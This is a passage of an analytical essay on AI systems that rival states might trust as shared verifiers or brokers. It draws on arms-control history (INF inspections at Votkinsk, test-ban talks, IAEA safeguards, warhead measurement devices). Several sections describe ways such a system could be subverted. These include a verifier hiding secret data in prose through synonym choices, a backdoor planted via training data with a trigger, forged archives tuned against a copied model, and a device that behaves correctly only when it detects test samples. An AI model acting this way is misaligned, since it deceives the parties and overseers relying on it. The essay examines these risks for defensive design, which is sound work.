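# Building AI systems that rival states would trust as verifiers and brokers

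## What a shared AI verifier or broker would do

A shared AI verifier is an AI system that two or more rival states rely on to assess evidence about whether each is keeping an agreement. A shared AI broker is one that such states rely on to carry confidential information between them, propose settlements or decide disputes. The states are the system's principals, meaning the parties on whose behalf it should act. Most AI systems serve one principal, or several who want roughly the same thing, but these principals are hostile to each other, and each would gain if the system secretly favored it.

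No rival states are publicly known to use either kind of system. Much of the interest comes from people who want agreements about AI itself. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for checking what AI computers are doing, argues that the rules the United States and China could negotiate will depend largely on whether each can verify them. Ben Harack, a researcher in AI governance, argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that investing in verification now can widen the range of agreements that are politically possible later, and in *AI Verification* (2026) that new tools could make such agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. The same tools might serve agreements on other subjects, such as arms control. In the fictional forecast *AI 2027*, the United States and China entrust a treaty to an AI that their own AI systems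 design together.

### Monitoring, verification and judgement

Suppose two states agree that neither will train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Monitoring means collecting data, such as electricity readings from data centres, records of which chips ran and when, and satellite photographs of building sites. Verification means assessing those data to reach a technical finding, for example that a site drew more power in March than its declared work required. The compliance judgement is the political decision about whether a state has broken the agreement. A government making that decision also considers non-technical questions, such as whether an accusation would wreck the agreement and what harm delay would do.

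Suppose the inspecting state initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its rival is running a secret project. Then the rival's power use jumps without explanation, which is ten times as likely if the project exists as if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the odds move from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9 per cent. A perfect verifier could report that figure and every step behind it. But whether 9 per cent justifies a public accusation, a request for a site visit or silence depends on the stakes, and the two states will probably disagree about the answer.

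A verifier is also limited by the information it receives. An AI that reads every record at a declared data centre may find no evidence of a second one that the owner has hidden. Finding the hidden one requires other sources, such as satellite images, intelligence or records of chip sales.

### Three jobs for a broker

A confidential go-between passes information between the parties within limits they have agreed on. Two states in a border dispute might each tell it privately the least they would accept, and it would tell them only whether any deal would satisfy both. A mediator also proposes terms, which either side can refuse. An arbitrator decides the dispute, and the parties agree in advance to be bound by the decision.

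Bias does different damage in each job. A biased go-between can leak or misreport information. A biased mediator can steer every proposal towards one side's end of the bargaining range, and the other side may never notice, because the proposal is still better for it than no deal. A side that loses before a biased arbitrator may notice the bias and still be unable to escape the ruling.

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, published in 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how such systems might work. In a negotiation, each party has its own AI delegate. The delegates talk through a neutral system that can receive private information without passing it on and that searches for terms both parties would welcome. An AI arbitrator reads the contract before any dispute and has the parties confirm its interpretation.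 If a dispute arises, it gathers documents, invites evidence from each side, simulates a debate between reasonable positions and issues a decision with reasons, which the parties can appeal to humans.

Forethought concedes that high-stakes negotiation needs security that does not exist today, and that the full version of AI arbitration needs more fairness than anyone can now achieve. It also says that an arbitrator's rulings help only if courts enforce them or the contract is self-enforcing. That condition is harder to meet between states, because no court can reliably compel a major power to comply.

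In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a limit that applies even to a flawless mediator. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know only what an item is worth to themselves, and either might value it more. No set of rules can complete every trade that would benefit both while also making honesty the best strategy for each, leaving neither worse off for taking part, and requiring no outside subsidy. In the textbook case, each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best possible rules complete a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter, which loses about 16 per cent of the available gains. Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes do best by misleading the mediator, and hopes for designs in which they seldom benefit from doing so. An AI broker could search more deals than a human and perhaps keep secrets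 better, but states would still have reasons to bluff.

### What the host fears and what the inspector fears

In any inspection, one state is the host, whose facilities, weapons or data are being examined, and the other side is the inspector, who wants evidence that the host is complying. The host fears that the verifier will leak information, so it wants certification, an assurance that the verifier is safe and reveals only what the two sides agreed to. The inspector fears that the host has rigged the verifier, so it wants authentication, an assurance that the verifier reports the truth.

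These two demands conflict. A host would like to build the device, keep it on its own soil and destroy it afterwards, because a device that has been near a secret might leak it. An inspector would like to bring its own device and take it home to dismantle. Arms controllers have worked on this problem for decades with information barriers, which measure secret data and release only an agreed answer. When two states inspect each other, each is both host and inspector, so a design that makes cheating easy for one makes it easy for the other.

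An AI verifier increases the host's worry, because it might read a ministry's entire archive and then write a report in ordinary prose. Prose can carry far more information than the single bit in a yes-or-no answer, and some of it can be hidden. Each choice between two synonyms can encode one bit, and about 43 such choices are enough to give a position anywhere on Earth to within about ten metres. A rigged verifier could therefore reveal the location of a missile site in a report that a human censor would pass as harmless. The obvious remedy is to restrict the verifier to a few fixed answers, but a bare "yes" gives the inspector no reasons to check.

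### Forethought's AI auditor

The most direct published description of a shared verifier is another of Forethought's sketches, under the heading of confidential monitoring and verification. It concerns two organisations, A and B, where A wants to prove something to B without handing over its confidential files. It runs as follows:

1. A and B jointly contract an AI auditor and specify the questions it must answer.
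2. The auditor reviews all of A's data, and asks for anything that seems important and may be missing.
3. It writes a report with its conclusions on those questions. The report also states how far the auditor is satisfied that it had good access and that nobody tried to distort its conclusions.
4. A and B both receive the report, and the auditor's servers then delete A's data.

The auditor would keep a set of hypotheses, such as "A trained a larger model than it declared", and link each one to the evidence for and against it, much as in the power-use calculation above. It would then choose what to examine next to tell the hypotheses apart, whereas a conventional measuring device performs one fixed test. In more ambitious versions, the hardware would give both sides reason to believe that it runs the agreed program and has no hidden way to send data out. Robots might also one day visit A's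 offices and interview its staff.

The auditor's statement about its own access is important because A supplies the data, and a dishonest A can supply a forged archive. Forethought acknowledges that checking an institution that actively manipulates its records is substantially harder than checking a careless one, and that confidential monitoring has to work in the harder case. One of the first projects it suggests is a system that tries to detect whether its environment is real or counterfeit. For early use it proposes legal audits, financial audits and supply chains, where a mistake costs money. On a Forethought podcast, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote several of its articles on coordination tools, and the researcher Rose Hadshar discuss "automated arms inspection", but the sketch includes no design for that setting.

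A simpler version already exists as a prototype. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* presents a scheme in which an openly available language model runs inside secure hardware and carries out, on private data, commands that both parties have agreed on. Its code and a live demonstration are public. The prototype shows that the components work together, but not that they would withstand a state's intelligence service. The same post separates technical problems, such as securing a network against a particular adversary, from process problems, such as how the parties agree on what the system should do and what happens when it is wrong. It argues that the process problems are the same whether an outside evaluator is auditing a friendly AI company or the parties are "two distrustful nation-states". That may be too optimistic, because a friendly company and its evaluator can settle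 an error with a phone call or, if that fails, in court.

### What an AI offers that a human inspector cannot

A host state might let an AI verifier read files it would never show a foreign official, because the AI can be shut down and its memory erased, whereas a human inspector would remember what they saw. Each state can examine its own identical copy of the AI for as long as it likes before signing anything. The AI can also read every record, while a human team would have to sample.

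The largest gain from using an AI auditor may be that it can be tested so thoroughly. The two states can build practice cases with known answers and run the auditor on them repeatedly, with no memory of earlier runs. If it makes no error in 3,000 independent cases, its error rate on cases of that kind is below about 1 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. No inspection team has ever had such a record. But this bound applies only to cases like those in the test, and an adversary will look for one that is different.

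How an adversary might do so depends on how developers make these systems. They train a language model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They start with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The network attempts a task, such as predicting the next word of a text, and a program adjusts the weights to make the next attempt slightly better. The finished weights determine how the model behaves, but nobody can yet work out that behaviour by reading them, as a programmer can with code.

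This leaves room for a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when it receives a particular input, called the trigger. Someone with access to the training data might add examples in which files with an unusual serial-number format are always labelled "compliant". The model could then perform perfectly on every test that doesn't include that format. Human inspectors can be corrupt too, but a bribe corrupts one person, whose colleagues of other nationalities may notice, while a backdoor is present in every copy of the model.

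If the host has a copy of the auditor's weights, it can also test forged archives on that copy until one passes, and only then invite the real inspection. Withholding the weights would prevent this, but the host would then have to let a system it has never examined into its archives.

Secure hardware addresses the narrower question of whether the running program is the one the parties agreed on. It usually takes the form of a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner should be unable to read. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it has loaded, and a distant party can check the signature. This check is only as reliable as the chip, and a state might not trust a rival's chipmakers or a machine in a rival's building. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which sets out the same proposal as the work on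 mutually trusted chips, describes a system meant to work without such trust. It uses taps on network cables, repeated computations whose results are cross-checked, and physical surveillance of the equipment. None of these measures can show whether the agreed program is itself honest.

Once the data are wiped, nobody can rerun the audit to check whether a disputed verdict was sound. The host wants the data erased immediately, but the inspector has reason to want them sealed and kept until any dispute is over.

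### Where things stand in late 2026

The United States and China now hold official talks about AI, but on a far more modest agenda. In September, shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington, teams from the two governments discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that after the summit the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with a further exchange due by November.

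Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda in a speech, the text of which the Treasury released on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) lists three items from it: sharing best practice on testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgement in command of the technology, and alerting each other to serious incidents through a direct line. In the same speech, he warned against "illusions" about the differences between the United States and China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

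Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged closer coordination against AI safety risks and insisted that AI stay under human control. Trump announced the next day that the two would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Neither report mentions a formal session of the dialogue. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent told CNBC the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes that understanding, so there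 is no text to verify yet.

None of these accounts mentions a shared verifier or broker. Even for the incident channel, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in a crisis, but that its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

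## Why adversaries accepted human inspectors

Rival states have long feared exposing secrets to each other's inspectors. An inspection that confirms a base holds no banned missiles, for instance, may also show the other side how best to attack the base. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this problem the main obstacle to arms control.

One model of arms control has a state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. A deal between them must meet two requirements, neither of which involves goodwill. Monitoring must be good enough that the first state would not gain by cheating, and it must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack or out-arm its rival than keep the deal.

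The first requirement compares what a cheat could gain with what it could lose. Let λ be the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitoring catches it if it does not. The programme costs k and brings a gain of G if it succeeds. S is the most that the other state can offer as a reward for compliance, which the cheat loses if monitors catch it or its new weapons come to light. Leaving aside the discounting of later payoffs, the deal deters cheating when

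(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

With λ = 0.1, k = 1, G = 50 and S = 10, monitoring must catch at least a third of secret programmes (τ ≥ 1/3) for a deal to work. If satellites would catch only a fifth, the state must let inspectors in. But if any monitoring that catches more than a quarter also reveals enough to make an attack attractive, no deal is possible, even though both states would be better off with one. If monitoring reveals that much only once it catches half, a deal is possible with a detection rate between one third and one half.

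Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring exposed nothing except compliance, some level of imperfect monitoring would always make a deal possible. They consider a neutral third party that would reveal only whether a state is complying, as a shared AI verifier is meant to do. They say a state might refuse such a monitor because it might be biased and conceal evidence of cheating, or because the rival might have penetrated it.

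A state may oppose inspections because they would reveal a weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed them partly because its Admiralty thought some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. The naval treaties of the same period needed no inspectors because large warships took years to build and spies could easily watch the work.

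### Three inspections or seven

In the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s, this conflict became a dispute over how many inspections to allow. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. According to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections in August 1960, while the United States suggested 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union said it might agree to two or three.

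The gap had briefly seemed smaller. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American account, describes two conversations between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and the Soviet deputy foreign minister, held without an interpreter. The Soviets came away believing Dean would accept two to four inspections a year, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Nikita Khrushchev accepted the supposed offer in December 1962, and John F. Kennedy had to tell him there was no such offer.

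Mark Daley, a Canadian professor who writes on AI and strategy, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that neither government's number came from a technical expert, and that each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had offered. The treaty signed that August did not cover underground tests, which removed the need for inspections on Soviet soil (JFK Library, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

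Two other Soviet positions in the talks bear on a shared verifier. Moscow rejected a worldwide detection system under a single administrator and wanted a three-man body that would not be prejudiced against any side. Khrushchev complained that the American plan would subject Soviet defence "to the will of a third party". Soviet leaders were more interested in machines, and in 1962 they took up the idea of automatic seismic stations, known as black boxes. Kennedy's science adviser warned that these could not replace visits by inspectors because so little was known about Soviet earthquakes.

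### A narrow job at Votkinsk

Twenty-five years later, the same two states admitted each other's inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of land-based missiles, many of them on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of. In the first round of talks, the United States had proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Coe and Vaynman report that American officials eventually concluded they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American factories. From 1986 they worked on a much narrower inspection proposal.

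The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official American history, describes the result. Up to 30 Americans could live outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, for up to 13 years. They could watch its gates around the clock and patrol its perimeter, but they could not go inside. The factory had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile with a very similar first stage. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres. The inspectors had to make sure that no SS-20 left the factory in an SS-25's canister.

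American inspectors weighed and measured railcars leaving the Soviet missile plant, and later X-rayed them with a system called CargoScan. They could also have eight missile canisters of their choice opened each year. If 80 missiles left in a year and one was an SS-20, eight random openings would have only a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If ten were SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would be about 67 per cent. A few openings could therefore deter significant cheating while the Soviet Union kept most of its canisters shut. American officials accepted that some violations could go undetected.

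The inspection protocol, available from the Federation of American Scientists, applied the same thinking to other sites. Inspectors could look inside structures and containers big enough to hold a banned item, but could only measure smaller ones from the outside. The host country escorted them, examined the inspectors' equipment on arrival and could impound anything unrelated to the treaty. The equipment was kept in a store that neither side could open alone. Under this approach, called managed access, the host lets inspectors see enough to answer the agreed question and shields the rest.

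These limits allowed the Soviet Union to admit people it had good reason to suspect of spying. Scott Ritter, who served on the first team at Votkinsk, writes in Truthdig's *Arms Control, With a Heart* that he was a Marine intelligence officer when the treaty was signed. As their own precaution, the Americans included counterintelligence officers in the teams that escorted Soviet inspectors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Moscow Summit*.

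Coe and Vaynman credit the agreement partly to its design and partly to a change of mind in Moscow, where political leaders decided that their generals were mostly protecting bureaucratic excess and incompetence. Vaynman's later book, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, finds that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can open the way to arms control. A well-designed verifier might therefore go unused for years until such a change comes.

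### The right to refuse a person

Under the INF protocol, each state listed up to 200 proposed inspectors, and the other had 20 days to reject any of them. It could later have an inspector removed from the list for breaking the rules or for a criminal offence on its territory. START I was the next major treaty between the two states. In the text on the Federation of American Scientists site, a state could reject a visiting inspector only over an indictment, a conviction or an earlier expulsion, but it could reject resident monitors, who would stay longest outside a factory, simply as unacceptable.

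The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, needs a state's consent for each inspector it assigns there. Its model agreement (hosted by the Federation of American Scientists) lets the state object to an inspector at any time, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the matter goes to the agency's Board of Governors. According to passages quoted in Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), the state may also have its own officials accompany inspectors, provided the officials do not delay them.

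A host can use the right of refusal to weaken inspection without ending it. Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors with expertise in uranium enrichment, about a third of the IAEA's most experienced core group for the country. Together, these withdrawals removed much of the expertise that the inspections needed. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, condemned the decision but conceded that the rules formally permitted it, Nuclear Engineering International reported. In June 2024 the Board called on Iran to reverse it (IAEA, 2024).

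States also object when a mandate grows. The model agreement confines the agency to the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that nuclear material has not gone into weapons. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and a state can require inspectors to read especially sensitive design documents on its own premises. In 2013 the agency's board reviewed a report on the "state-level concept", an approach that considers a country's nuclear activities as a whole. The report provoked a "decidedly vitriolic response", according to Rockwood's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, and some governments used the occasion to question older safeguards too. An AI that draws inferences from a ministry's entire archive would go much further than the state-level concept.

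### Reciprocity

The Soviet Union sent inspectors to a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. The plant had made motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987, and the United States offered it for inspection "for reasons of reciprocity". The Americans needed to watch the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk because a banned missile could be hidden among permitted ones there. The Soviet Union had less to learn at Magna, but its presence there meant that both states accepted the same kind of inspection.

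It also gave each side a way to answer bad treatment. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, American officials at Magna settled many questions by following the treaty and treating Soviet inspectors as the Soviet Union treated American ones. An escort who obstructed a Soviet team in Utah could expect the Soviets to retaliate against the American team in the Urals.

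Reciprocity meant that both sides had the same inspection rights, even though the Soviet Union had more to inspect. In the treaty's first six weeks the Americans carried out 108 inspections of Soviet sites, while Soviet teams checked 26 of the 31 sites in the United States and Western Europe, by a Soviet official's count in the Federation of American Scientists history. Equal rights may also be more useful than equal numbers of inspections for states whose AI industries differ in size and openness.

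### Who keeps the record

Inspectors at most INF sites could not take their own photographs and had to ask the escort to take them, with an instant camera that produced two prints, one for each side. An inspector and an escort both signed every measurement. Each government kept an original of the final report, to which the host could add written comments. The host therefore knew exactly what physical record had left the site, but it could not control what inspectors remembered. The protocol barred inspectors from disclosing what they had learned without their own government's permission, but that government was free to use the information itself.

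X-ray imaging was harder to agree on because it could reveal more than a tape measure could. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, Soviet officials had to approve CargoScan's technical documents, equipment and operating procedures before it could operate. In February 1990 they raised concerns about the storage of its magnetic tapes, the operating procedures and X-ray safety. The same history shows that the arrangement then came close to failing.

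On 1 March the Soviet side refused to allow a scan of a railcar carrying a missile out of the plant. The car waited in an American building, under constant observation, until 9 March, when plant officials said they were taking it away. The American commander declared a violation of treaty rights, had photographs taken and asked for the canister to be opened, and it was. Two more railcars left that day without a scan. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, and experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk. By the end of March the scanner was working under revised procedures.

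The inspectors had a second way to check the first missile, and the governments had a way to settle the argument. A shared AI verifier would need both. If the verifier were the only source of evidence, a dispute over its data storage could stop verification altogether.

Daley wants AI monitoring to have "filterability", meaning that the host can check what the monitoring system collected, kept and disclosed. The host then doesn't have to trust inspectors to ignore what they weren't there to inspect. He warns that a host must also consider what a rival could infer from stored data using better AI in the future. A record of when chips were busy may look harmless today but later reveal how a laboratory develops its models. Daley says no one yet knows whether such a system can be built to withstand a hostile state.

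### Iraq and the compromised third party

Two rival states rarely share an inspector. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors about 47 per cent of the time, partly because hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate. A verifier shared by the United States and China alone would therefore depart from what pairs of states have usually chosen.

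The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched for Iraq's banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, shows one danger of a supposedly neutral inspector. The CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting against Saddam Hussein, according to Coe and Vaynman, who draw on research by Gregory Koblentz. Saddam lived in palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work. The security office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him, so inspectors could hardly investigate the concealment without learning about his security.

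In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved palaces or one security office. Senior American officials took the obstruction, which the United States had helped to cause, as a sign of hidden weapons, though Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections if they had carried no such risk, and that the 2003 war would then not have happened. It is hard to be sure that the war would have been avoided, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and the United States was already trying to overthrow Saddam and might not have been satisfied by a clean report. There is better evidence that Iraq would have accepted the inspections, since it resisted mainly at the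 sites where they threatened the regime most.

The Soviet Union knew that the inspectors at Votkinsk worked for the United States, and it planned accordingly. The inspectors in Iraq were supposed to work for the United Nations, and Iraq had to guess which of them also worked for the United States.

### Which conditions an AI could meet

An AI verifier could meet some of these conditions about as well as people did:

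- The right to refuse. Each state could reject a model before signing. But a host could also reject the most capable models in turn, as Iran did with experienced inspectors, until only a weak one was left.
- Reciprocity. Both states could run the same model under the same rules. Their exposure might still differ, because a state with a free press has fewer secrets left to lose.
- A narrow mandate. The states could fix the questions in advance. Even so, a model may have to read a whole archive to answer one narrow question, whereas the Americans at Votkinsk never entered the factory.

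It could meet others better:

- Managed access. The host could let an AI read a secret design in a guarded room and then erase its memory there.
- Control over the record. Software could log every file the AI opened and every word it sent out. The two states would still have to agree on who keeps the log, as they did with the tapes at Votkinsk.

The remaining conditions have no real counterpart:

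- Nationality. INF inspectors had to be citizens of the state that sent them, so the host knew whose interests they served. A shared AI has no citizenship, and knowing which country built it would not settle whom it favours.
- Expulsion. A host could send one inspector home and inspections would continue with the others. Removing an AI for misconduct would mean removing every copy, which would halt all its inspections until the states agreed on a replacement.
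- Personal liability. INF inspectors had diplomatic immunity, but their own government could waive it, and they stayed bound to secrecy after their service ended. An AI has no career or liberty to lose, so any penalty would have to fall on the people who built it or ran it.

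## Measuring equipment built jointly for nuclear warheads

The inspectors at Votkinsk weighed, measured and X-rayed missiles, but they never had to confirm what was inside a warhead. That is harder because almost anything useful an inspector could measure about a warhead is secret. Since the late 1980s, scientists in several countries have built devices to do it. Each device sits in the host's building, examines an object the inspector isn't allowed to see, and gives a short result that both sides should be able to believe. A shared AI verifier would have to do the same with documents and computer records.

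### Why a warhead's radiation is secret

The plutonium and uranium in a warhead are radioactive, and each isotope emits gamma rays at its own fixed energies. A detector outside the container can count the rays that arrive at each energy, producing a graph called a spectrum. Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons plutonium, produces more than two dozen peaks that a detector can pick up through a typical warhead.

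The positions of the peaks identify the isotopes. Their heights depend on the amount of material, its shape and what surrounds it. Metal absorbs low-energy rays more than high-energy ones, so a physicist can compare two peaks from the same isotope to estimate how much material the rays passed through on the way out. A rival's weapons designers could work backwards from a good spectrum towards the design. A nuclear-armed state that showed such a spectrum to inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons might also break its promise under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to help others build them.

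The same detail makes a spectrum very hard to fake, so the host has to hide the data that the inspector would find most convincing.

### From a spectrum to a green light

The usual compromise is an attribute measurement. The two sides agree on a few properties, or attributes, that a genuine item should have, and they set a limit for each. The device measures the secret values, compares them with the limits and displays only the outcome. The AVNG, a Russian-built device, checks three attributes of plutonium in a sealed canister, as Kondratov, Livke and colleagues (2010), in *AVNG System Demonstration*, explain. The measurement runs roughly like this:

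1. A gamma-ray detector looks for the peaks of plutonium. If they are there, the first light turns green.
2. The device compares the peaks of two isotopes, plutonium-240 and plutonium-239. Weapons plutonium contains little plutonium-240, so a ratio below 0.1 gives a second green light.
3. A neutron counter surrounds the canister. Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split on their own and release several neutrons at once, and the rate of these bursts gives the mass of plutonium-240. If that mass is 231 grams and the gamma rays show that plutonium-240 makes up 6.6 per cent of the total, the canister holds 3.5 kilograms of plutonium. Anything above 2 kilograms gives a third green light.

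Three lights can form only eight patterns, so one measurement reveals at most three bits if nothing else leaks. The limits must stay fixed, because an inspector who could reset the mass limit between measurements would need only ten red or green answers to narrow a range of 0 to 8 kilograms to about 8 grams. The choice of limit can also be sensitive. One American device used 500 grams because the United States had already declassified the fact that all its plutonium weapon cores contain at least that much.

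An information barrier lets the inspector see only the lights. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* (MacArthur, 2002) recommends building it from several simple layers of hardware, software and procedure, so that no single failure releases a secret. It also advises collecting as little secret data as possible. In the American devices, metal enclosures blocked stray signals, and the computers held measurements only in memory that lost its contents without power. If someone opened a door at the wrong moment, a watchdog circuit cut the power.

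Three green lights show that an item is consistent with the host's declaration, but any canister with enough weapons-grade plutonium would produce them. A host could submit spare plutonium and keep the warhead. In *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, Göttsche and Kirchner (2014) therefore assess each technique partly by how well it characterises an item whose layout the inspector does not fully know. This weakness matters less when a treaty covers plutonium rather than warheads, because spare weapons plutonium then counts the same as plutonium from a warhead.

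### The American devices

Cesar Sastre of Brookhaven National Laboratory described one of the earliest designs in a 1988 report, *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*. Brookhaven built a prototype in the early 1990s. According to *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001), the prototype had a single digital circuit board, specially designed for a limited job. Several of the study's co-authors worked at Russian organisations, so experts from both sides had looked at the design. A small board leaves less for either side to check, and a later group chose the 6502, a 1970s processor, for much the same reason.

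In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) describes its purpose as working out the technical, legal and financial terms on which the agency could verify material that the two countries had released from their weapons programmes. Some of this material was plutonium whose shape or composition was still secret, so the agency could not use its ordinary instruments openly.

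American experts showed the partners a first prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999. Its purpose was to give the experts something concrete to debate. It checked the three attributes later used in the AVNG. Its neutron analyser ran the IAEA's standard software on a Windows desktop computer, which made it easy to build but gave the parties a lot of code to inspect. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) reports that the United States did not certify the prototype for secret items and that nobody authenticated it.

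*The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* describes the next demonstration, on 16 August 2000, when Russian officials at Los Alamos watched a new device measure a real pit, the core of a nuclear weapon. The device checked six attributes in about an hour. The three new ones were the plutonium's age, whether it was metal rather than oxide, and whether it was roughly symmetrical.

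The order of the measurements gave the visitors some reason to trust the lights. The operators first measured two unclassified samples in open mode, which displayed the full data. One was a lopsided stack of plutonium plates and the other was plutonium oxide, so each was expected to fail at least one test. The operators then measured the pit in secure mode, which showed only the lights. Afterwards the Russians chose one of the unclassified samples to be measured again in secure mode, to see whether the lights matched the earlier result. The operators also showed that the machine would shut down if anyone tried to breach the barrier.

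The pit had the declared characteristics, and the machine revealed no secret data. The Americans had certified the machine for use at their own facility, and White notes that they documented it as if Russia were going to authenticate it. The Russian visitors examined the equipment up close and questioned its designers, which is a much weaker check than taking a machine apart in their own laboratory. The demonstration is therefore much better evidence that a host can protect its secrets than that an inspector can trust the result.

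Between 2005 and 2008 another American team built a device from commercial parts rather than a custom board like Brookhaven's, reasoning that a manufacturer who did not know what a product was for had little reason to rig it. An inspector could also buy parts anonymously and compare them. But commercial products do many things that a verifier does not need. The device ran Windows XP and two commercial analysis programs, which a script controlled by imitating keyboard and mouse input. White concludes that the commercial parts made the device easier to build but harder to authenticate. The same would probably be true of a verifier built on a commercial language model.

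### A Russian machine with American observers

The AVNG came closest to being built jointly by rivals. According to *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019), the United States, Russia and the IAEA took part in the initial design, the United States paid for the machine, and VNIIEF, a Russian weapons institute in the closed city of Sarov, built it. The Russian team enclosed the detectors in a shielded room instead of a set of metal boxes, and relied more on software to control access to information than the Americans had.

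The two countries' barriers were otherwise quite similar. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, thinks this was mainly because both regarded the same data as secret. Experts met twice a year in the early stages, held monthly calls and wrote to each other freely. Their task was also narrow. It covered three attributes of one metal, and the two sides had already agreed that all three needed protection. Luke doubts that the Americans could have joined a discussion of which attributes were secret if that question had still been open.

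The finished machine was demonstrated in June 2009, about eight years after the first design requirements. The American observers were in Sarov but could not enter the area that held the machine, so they sat in a conference room with a telephone line to the operators. The operators filmed the work each morning, and the Americans watched the film with Russian experts in the afternoon.

They needed to know that the video was genuine. Each morning they gave the Russians an object that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's video. They also asked the operators to wave at the camera at particular moments, and once chose which plutonium sample the operators would measure next. Convincing AI-generated video would weaken this kind of evidence today.

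VNIIEF made four plutonium samples with certified mass and composition for the tests. The Russians also built an "imitator", which gave off neutrons and a wide range of gamma rays but contained no plutonium. A 3.5-kilogram sample of weapons-grade plutonium produced three green lights. Every other measurement gave the right pattern of lights, and the machine shut itself down correctly when the operators opened a door, pressed the emergency stop or cut the power.

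However, the tests left out the hardest case, a certified sample that weighed 2 kilograms and had an isotope ratio of 0.10, right at both limits. Kondratov and colleagues list no measurement of it during the three days. Measuring samples far from the limits shows that a machine works, but a host that wanted to cheat slightly would present items near them.

Luke concludes that adversaries can design a measuring system together, though it takes a great deal of work. He regrets that the project took so long and lost so many of its staff. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), two of whom worked on the project, are more reserved about it in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*. They think it explored some of the problems of joint development but was not a true case of it.

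### Whoever has the device last

The Americans authenticated the AVNG mainly by having it measure known samples. Luke calls this less than ideal, and the machine's two modes show why. Grooves in the side of a canister marked the contents as unclassified, so the AVNG could run in open mode. A dishonest builder could make a machine that measured correctly when it detected grooves and lit three green lamps whenever it did not.

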